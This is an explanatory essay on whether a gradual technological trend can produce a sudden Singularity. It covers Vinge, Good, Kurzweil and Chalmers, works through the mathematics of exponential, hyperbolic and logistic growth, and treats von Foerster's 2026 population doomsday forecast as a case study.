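# The Singularity argument: can a gradual trend lead to a sudden break when machines surpass human intelligence?

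## What does the Singularity argument claim, and what kind of break does it predict?

The Singularity is a predicted break in the course of history that would come when machines surpass human intelligence. Proponents observe that people have improved their tools, and later their computers, gradually and using only human brains. They argue that people will eventually build a machine more intelligent than themselves. The machine would then set the pace of invention, and the old trend would no longer be a guide to what comes next. Critics reply that a gradual trend gives no reason to expect a sudden break. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what "break" means, and writers on the Singularity have used the word in quite different ways.

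### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend, a pioneer of computing, about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark takes up one sentence and concerns technology and ways of life in general, not machines that outthink people.

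Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put greater-than-human intelligence at the centre of the argument. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reprints a passage from his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, where he compared the creation of such intelligence to the centre of a black hole. The Long Now Foundation explains that light cannot escape from inside a black hole's event horizon, and that at the singularity in the middle the laws of physics stop yielding predictions. Vinge thought novelists already faced a similar problem, because they could no longer write a believable story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war in between slowed things down. In a 2001 interview, also quoted in the dictionary, Vinge said that he and von Neumann both expected an unknowable future, but that his own reason was that technology would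 create something smarter than a human.

The fullest early statement of the argument is Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought superhuman minds might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He argued that once such minds drove progress, it would speed up, including progress in making still more intelligent minds. Here he drew on the statistician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Vinge expected this acceleration to lead to a point "where our models must be discarded".

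Vinge based his predicted date for the Singularity on a hardware trend, its speed on a runaway process, and the strangeness of its outcome on the gap between human and superhuman minds. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Three schools that disagree

Later writers added more meanings. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine, from accelerating change to literally infinite progress, and complained that mixing them up causes much of the confusion. He sorted most of the literature into the three schools that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had described in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Yudkowsky gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

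The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technology helps produce more technology, so change speeds up, and that people misjudge the future because they expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given invention, including artificial intelligence, will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has drawn many such curves, is the best-known advocate.

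Vinge represents the event horizon school. Its core claim is that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that a technology that improves on human intelligence will produce a future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting what a mind that surpasses people at everything will do would require being as intelligent as that mind. Similarly, to predict where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move next, you would have to play chess as well as it does.

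The intelligence explosion school, whose advocates include Good and Yudkowsky, focuses on a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that in turn increases intelligence. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process would resemble a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom triggers, on average, fewer than one other and runs away if it triggers more than one. On this view, the process produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before it reaches physical limits.

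Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the event horizon school by trying to outguess a superhuman mind. The forecast also contradicts the intelligence explosion school, because researchers who think at the speed of transistors would not keep to a timetable that human researchers set. The event horizon and intelligence explosion schools also contradict each other, because if the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can justifiably predict that it will contain a rapid ascent to the limits of physics.

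The strong event horizon claim, that nothing beyond the Singularity can be predicted, looks like the weakest of these. A partial loss of predictability is much easier to defend, since someone who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still expect Deep Blue to win. Vinge did not hold to the strong claim consistently. Vinge's 1993 paper describes the minds of the new era, which would exchange thoughts at very high bandwidth and might copy and merge parts of themselves. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, said only that what lies beyond the Singularity is less predictable than what came before. But Vinge (2007), in the Long Now Foundation talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, called events after the Singularity as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm".

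The loop described by the intelligence explosion school is now called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems and the improved systems do the next round of work. AI companies use the term for their own plans and worries, sometimes in a narrower sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that the company has not yet reached that point and that the outcome is not inevitable. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a plainer description, in which each new version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could come from the previous one without human involvement.

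An intelligence explosion is one possible result of recursive self-improvement, but self-improvement can also continue with each round yielding less than the one before. According to AISafety.info, which writes introductions to the field, researchers working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) no longer use the word "singularity" much because its meaning has varied so widely.

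### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per period, so its doubling time stays the same, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Such growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates that a quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that one doubling every two years still takes twenty. He therefore thinks exponential growth is often too slow for what people mean by an intelligence explosion.

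An exponential curve also has no special point. On an ordinary graph it seems to lie flat for a long time and then shoot upwards, but where the upturn appears depends on the scale of the axes. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh points out that the same growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios.

In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. An example is 1/(5 − t), where t is the time in years. Its value is 0.25 in year 1, 0.5 in year 3 and 1 in year 4. It reaches 2 six months later and 4 three months after that. The doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit in before year 5, when the formula divides by zero. This happens because the feedback is stronger than in exponential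 growth, where a quantity twice as large grows twice as fast. Here it grows four times as fast, because growth is proportional to the square of the size. Sandberg gives the general rule that if growth is proportional to the size raised to any power above 1, the formula reaches infinity in finite time.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a scenario with exactly this timing, which he quotes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky and calls the speed explosion. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, so speed becomes infinite four years after the machines take over. Thorstad cites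 a model with a shorter timetable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.

Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. A logistic series that begins by doubling yearly and has a ceiling of 100 runs roughly 1, 2, 4, 7.5, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84, 91. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow this way if the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, because each discovery would leave fewer to find and the search would slow down. A few writers have used "Singularity" for the midpoint of such a curve, where growth is fastest and begins to slow. Yudkowsky dismisses this usage because it supplies a definition but no argument that anything important happens at that point.

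### Four things that "break" can mean

A measure of technology might start at 1 in year 0 and double every year, reaching 8 in year 3. If the doubling continues, it will reach 16 in year 4. The table shows four ways this expectation could fail.

| Kind of break | What follows the 8 of year 3 | What gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 800 in year 4 | The level: the quantity jumps far above its trend |
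| Bend | The doubling time falls from twelve months to three, which gives 16, 32, 64 and, by year 4, 128 | The growth rate |
| Pole | Doublings take six months, then three, then six weeks, as in the formula 8/(4 − t) | The formula, which has no value in year 4 |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can say | The forecasters' models |

A step skips the values in between. The old trend would have reached 800 only between year 9 and year 10, so the step adds more than five years of progress at once. With a bend, the quantity still passes through 9, 10, 11 and every other value on its way up, but it now grows sixteenfold a year instead of doubling.

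Hardly anyone expects a real pole. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule out unlimited speed and intelligence, but adds that human brains are probably nowhere near the limits. Sandberg regrets that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as a belief in infinite quantities. He sides with researchers who read a pole as an idealisation, a sign that some abrupt change of regime is coming. This seems right, but it means a pole shows only that the formula must fail before a certain date, not whether faster growth, slower growth or collapse comes afterwards.

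Unlike the other kinds of break, a prediction horizon concerns what forecasters know. The quantity might do anything beyond the horizon, including continue to 16. Vinge chose the word "singularity" with this in mind. He explained in 2005 that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there has to become infinite.

The schools can now be matched with the breaks. The event horizon school predicts a prediction horizon. The intelligence explosion school predicts at least a bend, since research would move from the speed of neurons to the speed of transistors. If every round of improvement also shortens the next one by a constant factor, the doubling time goes on falling and the simplest formula for the process has a pole. The accelerating change school, taken at its word, predicts none of the four, because its curve simply carries on. (Some of its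 members fit curves whose growth rate itself rises, and some of those curves do have a pole.)

A steady trend can produce a Singularity by crossing a threshold. Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises steadily from a very low level. Suppose machines start at zero and gain two points a year, and all humans score between 96 and 100. For the first 48 years, every machine is less intelligent than every person. About two years later, the best machine is more intelligent than anyone. History may well change course at that point, even though machines have improved at the same rate throughout.

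### Continuous change can still be sudden

In mathematics, a continuous quantity is one that makes no jumps. Only the step in the table fails this test outright. Knowing that progress is continuous therefore tells us very little about how much time people would have to adjust. Much of the argument over whether AI progress will be gradual comes from confusing continuity with speed. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that publishes a textbook on the subject, distinguishes them, treating speed as a measure of how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and continuity as a measure of surprise.

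A gradual trend can still be very steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, in that no spot is much higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away, but is still too steep to ski down safely. The post discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would need about three years to get from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems to follow within another year. The forecast change is continuous, but a student could start a degree before it and graduate after it. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce a hundred-thousandfold and might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

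Vinge's terms for the range of possibilities, "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff", are still in use. In a soft takeoff, Vinge said in 2005, the transition takes years, and people may not agree on when it began or ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. Either could be a bend in the strict sense.

The change may also be hard to see coming. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky accepts that progress may look gradual in retrospect, when historians know which quantity to plot, but doubts that it looks gradual to people at the time. How often they measure also matters, because someone who checked the bending series in the table only once a year would record 8 and then 128, and could easily mistake the bend for a step.

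## Can a break be read off a smooth curve?

Some forecasters predict the Singularity by fitting a curve to measurements of past progress, extending it into the future and looking for a break. This can work only if the curve contains a break, as a hyperbola does and an exponential does not. In 1960, three researchers used a hyperbola to calculate that the human population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the prediction was wrong.

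### Kurzweil's route to 2045

Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that evolution, in technology as in biology, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so each stage takes less time than the one before. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology eventually reaches its limits. He argues that another then takes over, as when computing moved from relays to vacuum tubes and later to transistors, so the overall curve keeps rising exponentially. He also thinks the growth rate itself slowly increases.

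In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes how Kurzweil derives a date from the trend. Kurzweil makes what Kelly calls a very crude comparison between the processing power of neurons and that of transistors, and marks the point where computers overtake brains, which Kelly reports as about 2040. Kurzweil's own date, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, is 2045. He puts one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and all of humanity, roughly 10^10 people, at 10^26. If the price of computing keeps falling on trend, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A world that spends a trillion dollars a year on computers would then add a billion times the capacity of all the human brains alive when he wrote, every year. Kurzweil considers this enough to transform human life.

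In 2045 the curve crosses a threshold that Kurzweil chose, a factor of a billion. If he had chosen a million, his date would have come ten doublings earlier, since ten doublings make roughly a factor of a thousand. The curve continues past the threshold as before, so the reason to expect a break there has to come from something other than the curve.

### Why an exponential has no knee

The point where an exponential curve appears to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph, as a worked example shows. People often call this point the "knee" and are tempted to identify it with the Singularity.

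A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches just over a million by year 20. On a graph with an ordinary linear scale that ends at that point, the curve stays below 1 percent of the graph's height until about year 13, then seems to bend and rise sharply. If the graph continues to year 40, the vertical axis has to reach about a trillion. The bend, or knee, now appears at about year 33, and the value at year 13 is only about a hundred-millionth of the graph's height. The knee always appears between six and seven doublings before the right-hand edge, because growing from 1 percent to 100 percent of the final value takes that many doublings.

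Since 2^(t+10) = 1,024 × 2^t, moving ten years along the curve multiplies every value by 1,024, and rescaling the vertical axis cancels the multiplication. The curve therefore has the same shape looking back from year 30 as it does from year 20. Kelly's essay reproduces plots by Philip Winston that show this. The first plot has a curve that seems to go vertical thirty years ahead. When Winston extends the curve by ten years, that stretch looks flat and a new vertical stretch appears at the new edge.

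Kelly concludes that the Singularity is meaningless because it is always near. He is right that a break seems near from every point on an exponential curve. But calling the Singularity meaningless goes too far, because a smooth curve can still cross a threshold, as in Sandberg's model of steadily improving machines. Kelly's argument refutes only people who locate the break in the steep part of the graph.

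### A curve that does contain a break

In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten notes that machine intelligence could become literally infinite only if its doubling time shrank to zero. By his count, computing capacity under Moore's law doubled about 33 times in fifty years, a gain of roughly ten billion times, but the doubling time stayed near 18 months.

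Even growth faster than any exponential need not become infinite at a finite date. Measured from 1, the formula 2^(2^t) has doubled twice by year 1, four times by year 2, eight times by year 3 and 1,024 times by year 10. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but its value is finite at every date. Kurzweil's exponential with a rising growth rate can behave the same way, so his law does not imply an infinity either.

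A pole needs stronger feedback. The simplest case is growth proportional to the square of the size:

dy/dt = k y²

Dividing both sides by y² gives (1/y²) dy/dt = k. The left-hand side is the speed at which the reciprocal, 1/y, falls. So the reciprocal falls by the same amount k every year:

1/y = 1/y₀ − k t

Here y₀ is the starting value. A straight line that slopes downwards must reach zero, and when 1/y reaches zero, y is infinite. Solving for y gives y = y₀ / (1 − k y₀ t), which has its pole at t = 1/(k y₀). With y₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, the formula is 10/(10 − t) and the pole comes in year 10. An exponential also makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but that line slopes upwards and can go on for ever.

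In Sandberg's general case, where the power can be anything above 1, the date of the pole is very sensitive to the power. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) write the law as dA/dt = c A^(1+ε), which has a pole at time 1/(ε c A₀^ε), where A₀ is the starting value. With c = 0.1 and a starting value of 1, the pole comes after 10 years if ε is 1, 100 years if it is 0.1 and 1,000 years if it is 0.01. To date a pole, a forecaster therefore has to know ε, the strength of the feedback, quite accurately.

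Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity, and says that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment under the post. He pointed out that world population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1 percent, and that almost every measure of human output shows the same pattern over the long run. Christiano agrees that growth rates cannot rise indefinitely, but asks whether they could still reach 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would call a singularity. The curve would then bend without going to infinity, and the long record of population is the obvious place to look for precedents.

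One of Kurzweil's own charts also implies a pole. *Countdown to Singularity* plots major events in the history of life and technology, with the wait until the next event on one axis and the time before the present on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points form a nearly straight line. If the two quantities shrink in proportion along that line, each wait is a fixed fraction of the time left before the present, which is hyperbolic growth with its pole at the present. Kelly reports that the line stopped about thirty years before the present, and that when the blogger Kevin Drum continued it, the extended line placed the Singularity in the present.

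Kelly thinks that a chart-maker in 1800 would have got the same result for 1800. That is true if the chart-maker also listed recent events more densely than ancient ones, which seems likely, since people remember the recent past in more detail. Moving the end date by a century also hardly changes the position of an event a million years back, so only the last few points on the line help date the pole, and the choice of events is most arbitrary for those points.

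### The forecast for Friday, 13 November 2026

Population counts are much better data than lists of milestones. *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, used them to make the most famous hyperbolic forecast. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors, starts from the growth rate per head, which is the birth rate minus the death rate. For fruit flies in a milk bottle, this rate falls as the population rises, because more flies compete for the same food, and the population levels off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors suggested that people differ from flies because they can communicate and so form coalitions against nature. A larger population may form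 more effective coalitions, so the growth rate per head might rise with numbers.

To check this, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that seemed merely to copy one another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the curve derived above from dy/dt = k y². The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 percent. The pole lies at 2026.87, and 87 percent of the way through 2026 is the middle of November. The paper chose Friday the 13th, which was also von Foerster's birthday, although the stated margin of error was five and a half years either way.

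The forecast did well for about three decades. Umpleby, a cybernetics scholar, lists a 1987 follow-up titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Accounts differ slightly on when the population fell behind. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives a date of around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead of the curve in 1994, and Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* gives a date of around 2000.

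By 2026 the 1960 formula was clearly wrong. It gives about 480 billion people for 1 July 2026, while Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations figures, gives 8.30 billion. On 13 November the population was still about 8.3 billion and growing at less than 1 percent a year.

The growth rate departed from the curve much earlier than the population did. The formula implies a rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1994. The actual rate peaked in the 1960s at about 2.1 percent and then declined. Because that peak was higher than the formula required, the population moved ahead of the curve and stayed ahead into the 1990s, long after the acceleration had ended. According to 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, the population scientist Joel Cohen told *Popular Science* that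 von Foerster's picture was correct at the very moment it stopped being correct. A forecaster who watched only the total population would have noticed the change about thirty years late.

According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), better medicine, hygiene and food production drove the population boom by keeping more children alive. Once parents could expect their children to survive, they had fewer of them, and population growth slowed. Contraception and the move to cities reinforced the change. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* quotes the demographer Frank Swiaczny, who puts the worldwide average at four children per woman in the mid-1970s and about 2.2 today. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

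The 24 estimates showed none of this. The authors had assumed that a larger population would make people better at surviving and multiplying. People did get better at surviving, but they stopped having more children as a result. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slower population growth broke the feedback loop between people and technology, and that AI might restore it by letting money buy researchers. The population curve cannot confirm this claim about causes.

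It would be unfair to call von Foerster a failed prophet. His paper called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster and says he meant the date as a joke with a serious purpose, to show how hopeless a fixed model is when the system it describes can adapt. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, adds that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character in his replies to critics. Whatever he intended, his equation did fit past population data and later stopped fitting.

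The curve also fits the distant past poorly. Extended backwards, it reaches a population of one about 200 billion years ago, which the paper notes is long before the universe existed. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700. His extrapolated pole is 2030. A hyperbola can evidently fit three centuries of growth very well and still be useless for predicting the last few decades before its pole.

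### Why physicists read a pole as a failure of the model

Physicists often meet infinities in their formulas, and they usually conclude that they have used an approximation outside its range. A standard example is a simplified theory of airflow in which the pressure on a wing grows in proportion to 1/√(1 − M²), where M is the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. At the speed of sound, the formula divides by zero. Aircraft have flown through that speed since 1947, and the pressure stayed finite. The theory left out effects that hardly matter at low speeds but become decisive near the speed of sound.

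A small change to the growth law can just as easily remove the hyperbola's pole. Suppose the true law is dy/dt = 0.1 y² (1 − y/100). At the start, when y is 1, the factor (1 − y/100) lowers the growth rate by 1 percent, too little to detect in data that scatter by 7 percent. But with this factor, y no longer becomes infinite at year 10. It climbs steeply, passes 50 shortly after year 10, and then levels off at 100.

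Li and colleagues find something similar for a model of AI research in which better software speeds up the search for still better software. If each improvement takes a fixed time to come into use, however short, the model no longer has a pole, the date at which growth becomes infinite, although growth can remain faster than exponential. When they let improvements arrive at random intervals, the pole has a range of possible dates, and the uncertainty, as a share of the time remaining, does not shrink as the pole approaches. Even someone who knew the growth law exactly could not predict the day. Li and colleagues add that Chan and co-authors, whose equations they start from, also treat infinite progress in finite time as the point where the model breaks down.

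A pole can still be a useful warning. Drag does rise sharply near the speed of sound, and engineers had to redesign their aircraft. In the example with a ceiling of 100, the pole gives a good estimate of when the steep rise comes. For population the estimate was poor, because growth had begun to slow more than half a century before the pole. The formula looks the same in all these cases, so we can tell them apart only if we know what it leaves out.

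### Three curves, one early record

The difficulty appears even in data without noise. The table shows three quantities that start at 1: the hyperbola 10/(10 − t), the exponential e^(0.11t), and the logistic curve 4/(1 + 3e^(−0.16t)), which has a ceiling of 4.

| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
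| 5 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.70 |
| 9 | 10 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 20 | no meaningful value | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| 40 | no meaningful value | 81 | 3.98 |

The curves stay within 3 percent of one another up to year 3, so any of them would fit three years of slightly noisy measurements very well. In year 9 the hyperbola reaches 10 and would become infinite a year later, while the other two are still below 3. After that, the exponential grows without limit and the logistic curve levels off just below 4.

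The curves' growth rates diverge sooner than their levels. Over the first three years the hyperbola's rate rises from 10 to about 14 percent a year, the exponential's stays at 11, and the logistic's falls from 12 to about 10. But growth rates are harder to measure, because they depend on small differences between noisy numbers. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer must record to tell acceleration from steady growth. This observer sees each improvement arrive and knows the initial pace, which is much more information than real observers have. If each improvement raises the pace of the next by 1 percent, then by their formula the ideal observer needs to record about 70 improvements for an error rate of 5 percent.

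The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues more generally that growth in nature follows logistic curves, or S-curves, and that Kurzweil mistakes the early part of one for an exponential. Kevin Kenny, a reader who commented on Felten's post, noted that many processes that look exponential are actually logistic, and that in practice the turning point is nearly impossible to predict until it is close.

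Kurzweil can answer that his law already allows each technology its own S-curve and relies on the next technology to take over. A chain of S-curves can add up to something close to an exponential, but the past record shows only that a successor has appeared so far, and each new one has to be invented. Modis's objection also has a weakness, because the early data don't show whether the ceiling is 4 or 400, just as they don't show whether there is a pole. He can justifiably say that growth will level off, but if the ceiling is far above human intelligence, it will level off too late to prevent a Singularity.

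The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) is harsher in *Singular Simplicity*, dismissing the trend line that leads to the Singularity as a "simple-minded extrapolation of an existing pattern". His best example is devices that let people send signals from the brain to a computer. Users managed 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that such communication would be as fast as speech by 2020.

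Two data points can support almost any forecast. The rate reaches about 22 letters per minute in 2020 if it rises by the same amount each year, but about 179,000 if it rises by the same percentage. Speech, at several hundred letters per minute, falls between the two. Nordmann himself objects that the extrapolation ignores the mechanism, because users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and nothing in the trend showed how to remove that limit. He also observes that Moore's law held so well partly because chip makers adopted it as their plan and spent vast sums to meet it. Other technologies do not automatically receive the same effort.

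Nordmann is less convincing when he denies that technology has sped up at all. He compares his own lifetime with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics. The comparison depends on which inventions one counts, and readers sent in long lists of others. One reader also replied that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for the Singularity, which depends on whether people can build an AI that improves itself. Nordmann offers little argument against a Singularity based on self-improving AI.

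### The dilemma, and the best reply to it

If a fitted exponential continues to hold, progress goes on as before and there is no break. A break would mean that the curve no longer holds, so the data behind it would no longer support a forecaster's claims about what follows.

A hyperbola contains its own break, at the pole where it becomes infinite. Real growth must leave the curve before that point, and the fit does not show when. Growth could still become dramatic enough for most purposes first, since the hyperbola in the table is growing by 100 percent a year by year 9. But the acceleration would have to last until then, and in the case of population it ended two-thirds of a century before the pole.

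A better reply uses the trend only to estimate when human-level machines will arrive. The prediction of a break rests on a separate causal argument, that such machines would speed up the research that produces their successors. Vinge's 1993 paper has this structure, which is logical. Someone who heats a pan of water and plots its temperature gets a steady line, with no hint that anything will happen at 100 degrees. The line still helps to predict when the water will boil if they know from another source that water boils at 100.

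The reply also shortens the extrapolation, because the trend has to last only until the machines arrive. Even a large error in the estimated computing power needed for human-level intelligence changes the arrival date fairly little. If the estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, a doubling time of 18 months delays the date by only fifteen years. That a given amount of computing power would produce human-level intelligence is a separate assumption, which a graph of hardware prices cannot justify.

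Still, people who accept the reply must also accept that a chart showing smooth progress over thousands of years is no evidence for the break, however straight its line. They also can't use the trend to predict dates after the machines arrive, as Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law to 2099 already implied. This counts against Kurzweil, who expects machines to reach human level by 2029 and then extends the same curve another sixteen years to get to 2045. If the reply is right, his curves can support the 2029 date at most, and predictions about anything later need the causal argument.

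## How does the argument get from human-level machines to an intelligence explosion?

The causal argument that Kurzweil's curves need comes from I. J. Good. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he said that once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will clearly follow. The most quoted version is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), often dated to 1965. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

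Chalmers fills in a missing step by supposing that people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every machine after that.

This is enough to make each machine more intelligent than its maker, but not to produce an explosion. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and so on also rises at every step, yet it never gets past 2.

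A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley exposed the same gap with a parody, which Chalmers retells in his 2012 reply to critics. In the parody, a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of those activities, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that this fails because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and because human brains limit how much anyone can learn. A defender of Good's argument therefore has to show that designing machines is different from training teachers.

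### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divides the argument into stages, so that critics have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI within centuries. The extension premise is that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and the amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that.

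Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a Singularity as a defeater, because the argument would then be nearly true by definition. For example, if better designs became too hard to find, that would not count as a defeater, and he would be wrong.

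Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour. If the brain is a machine, he argues, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the result will be AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in this second argument. Even if evolution rarely produces intelligence, anyone who can ask about it must live where it did, so our existence doesn't show that evolution is likely to produce it. Chalmers accepted in 2012 that such doubts make the evolutionary argument secondary.

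The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. So although brain emulation best supports the equivalence premise, it does not by itself support the extension premise. Chalmers answers that emulated brains would help people find another method, since researchers could run them on faster hardware, group them in large clusters or modify them. He thinks machine learning, the method behind today's AI systems, is likely to be extendible.

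Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough, because the premise only requires machines to go from human level to somewhat above it. This seems right, but the amplification premise must then account for most of the increase in intelligence.

### An induction that uses no trend

Chalmers supports the amplification premise with mathematical induction. This kind of proof shows that a claim holds for the first case, and that if it holds for any case, it also holds for the next.

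AI₀ creates the first AI+, AI₁, which is more intelligent than AI₀ by an amount δ (delta). The induction requires that each machine from AI₁ onward can and will create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ. Since each generation adds at least δ, enough generations will reach any level of intelligence, including AI++.

Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio. Suppose AI₀ has an intelligence of 1, each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and AI++ begins at 100. Generation n then has an intelligence of 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 in generation 49.

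Chalmers does not base this calculation on the historical record, so the objection that a smooth past cannot justify a sudden break does not apply to it. He even rejects hardware trends as a guide to when AI will arrive, because he thinks the main obstacle is software. Good also distrusted simple extrapolation. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he complained that most scientists in Alan Turing's day relied on "primitive scientific induction" when they considered thinking machines. He presumably meant that they generalised from the fact that only living things had ever thought.

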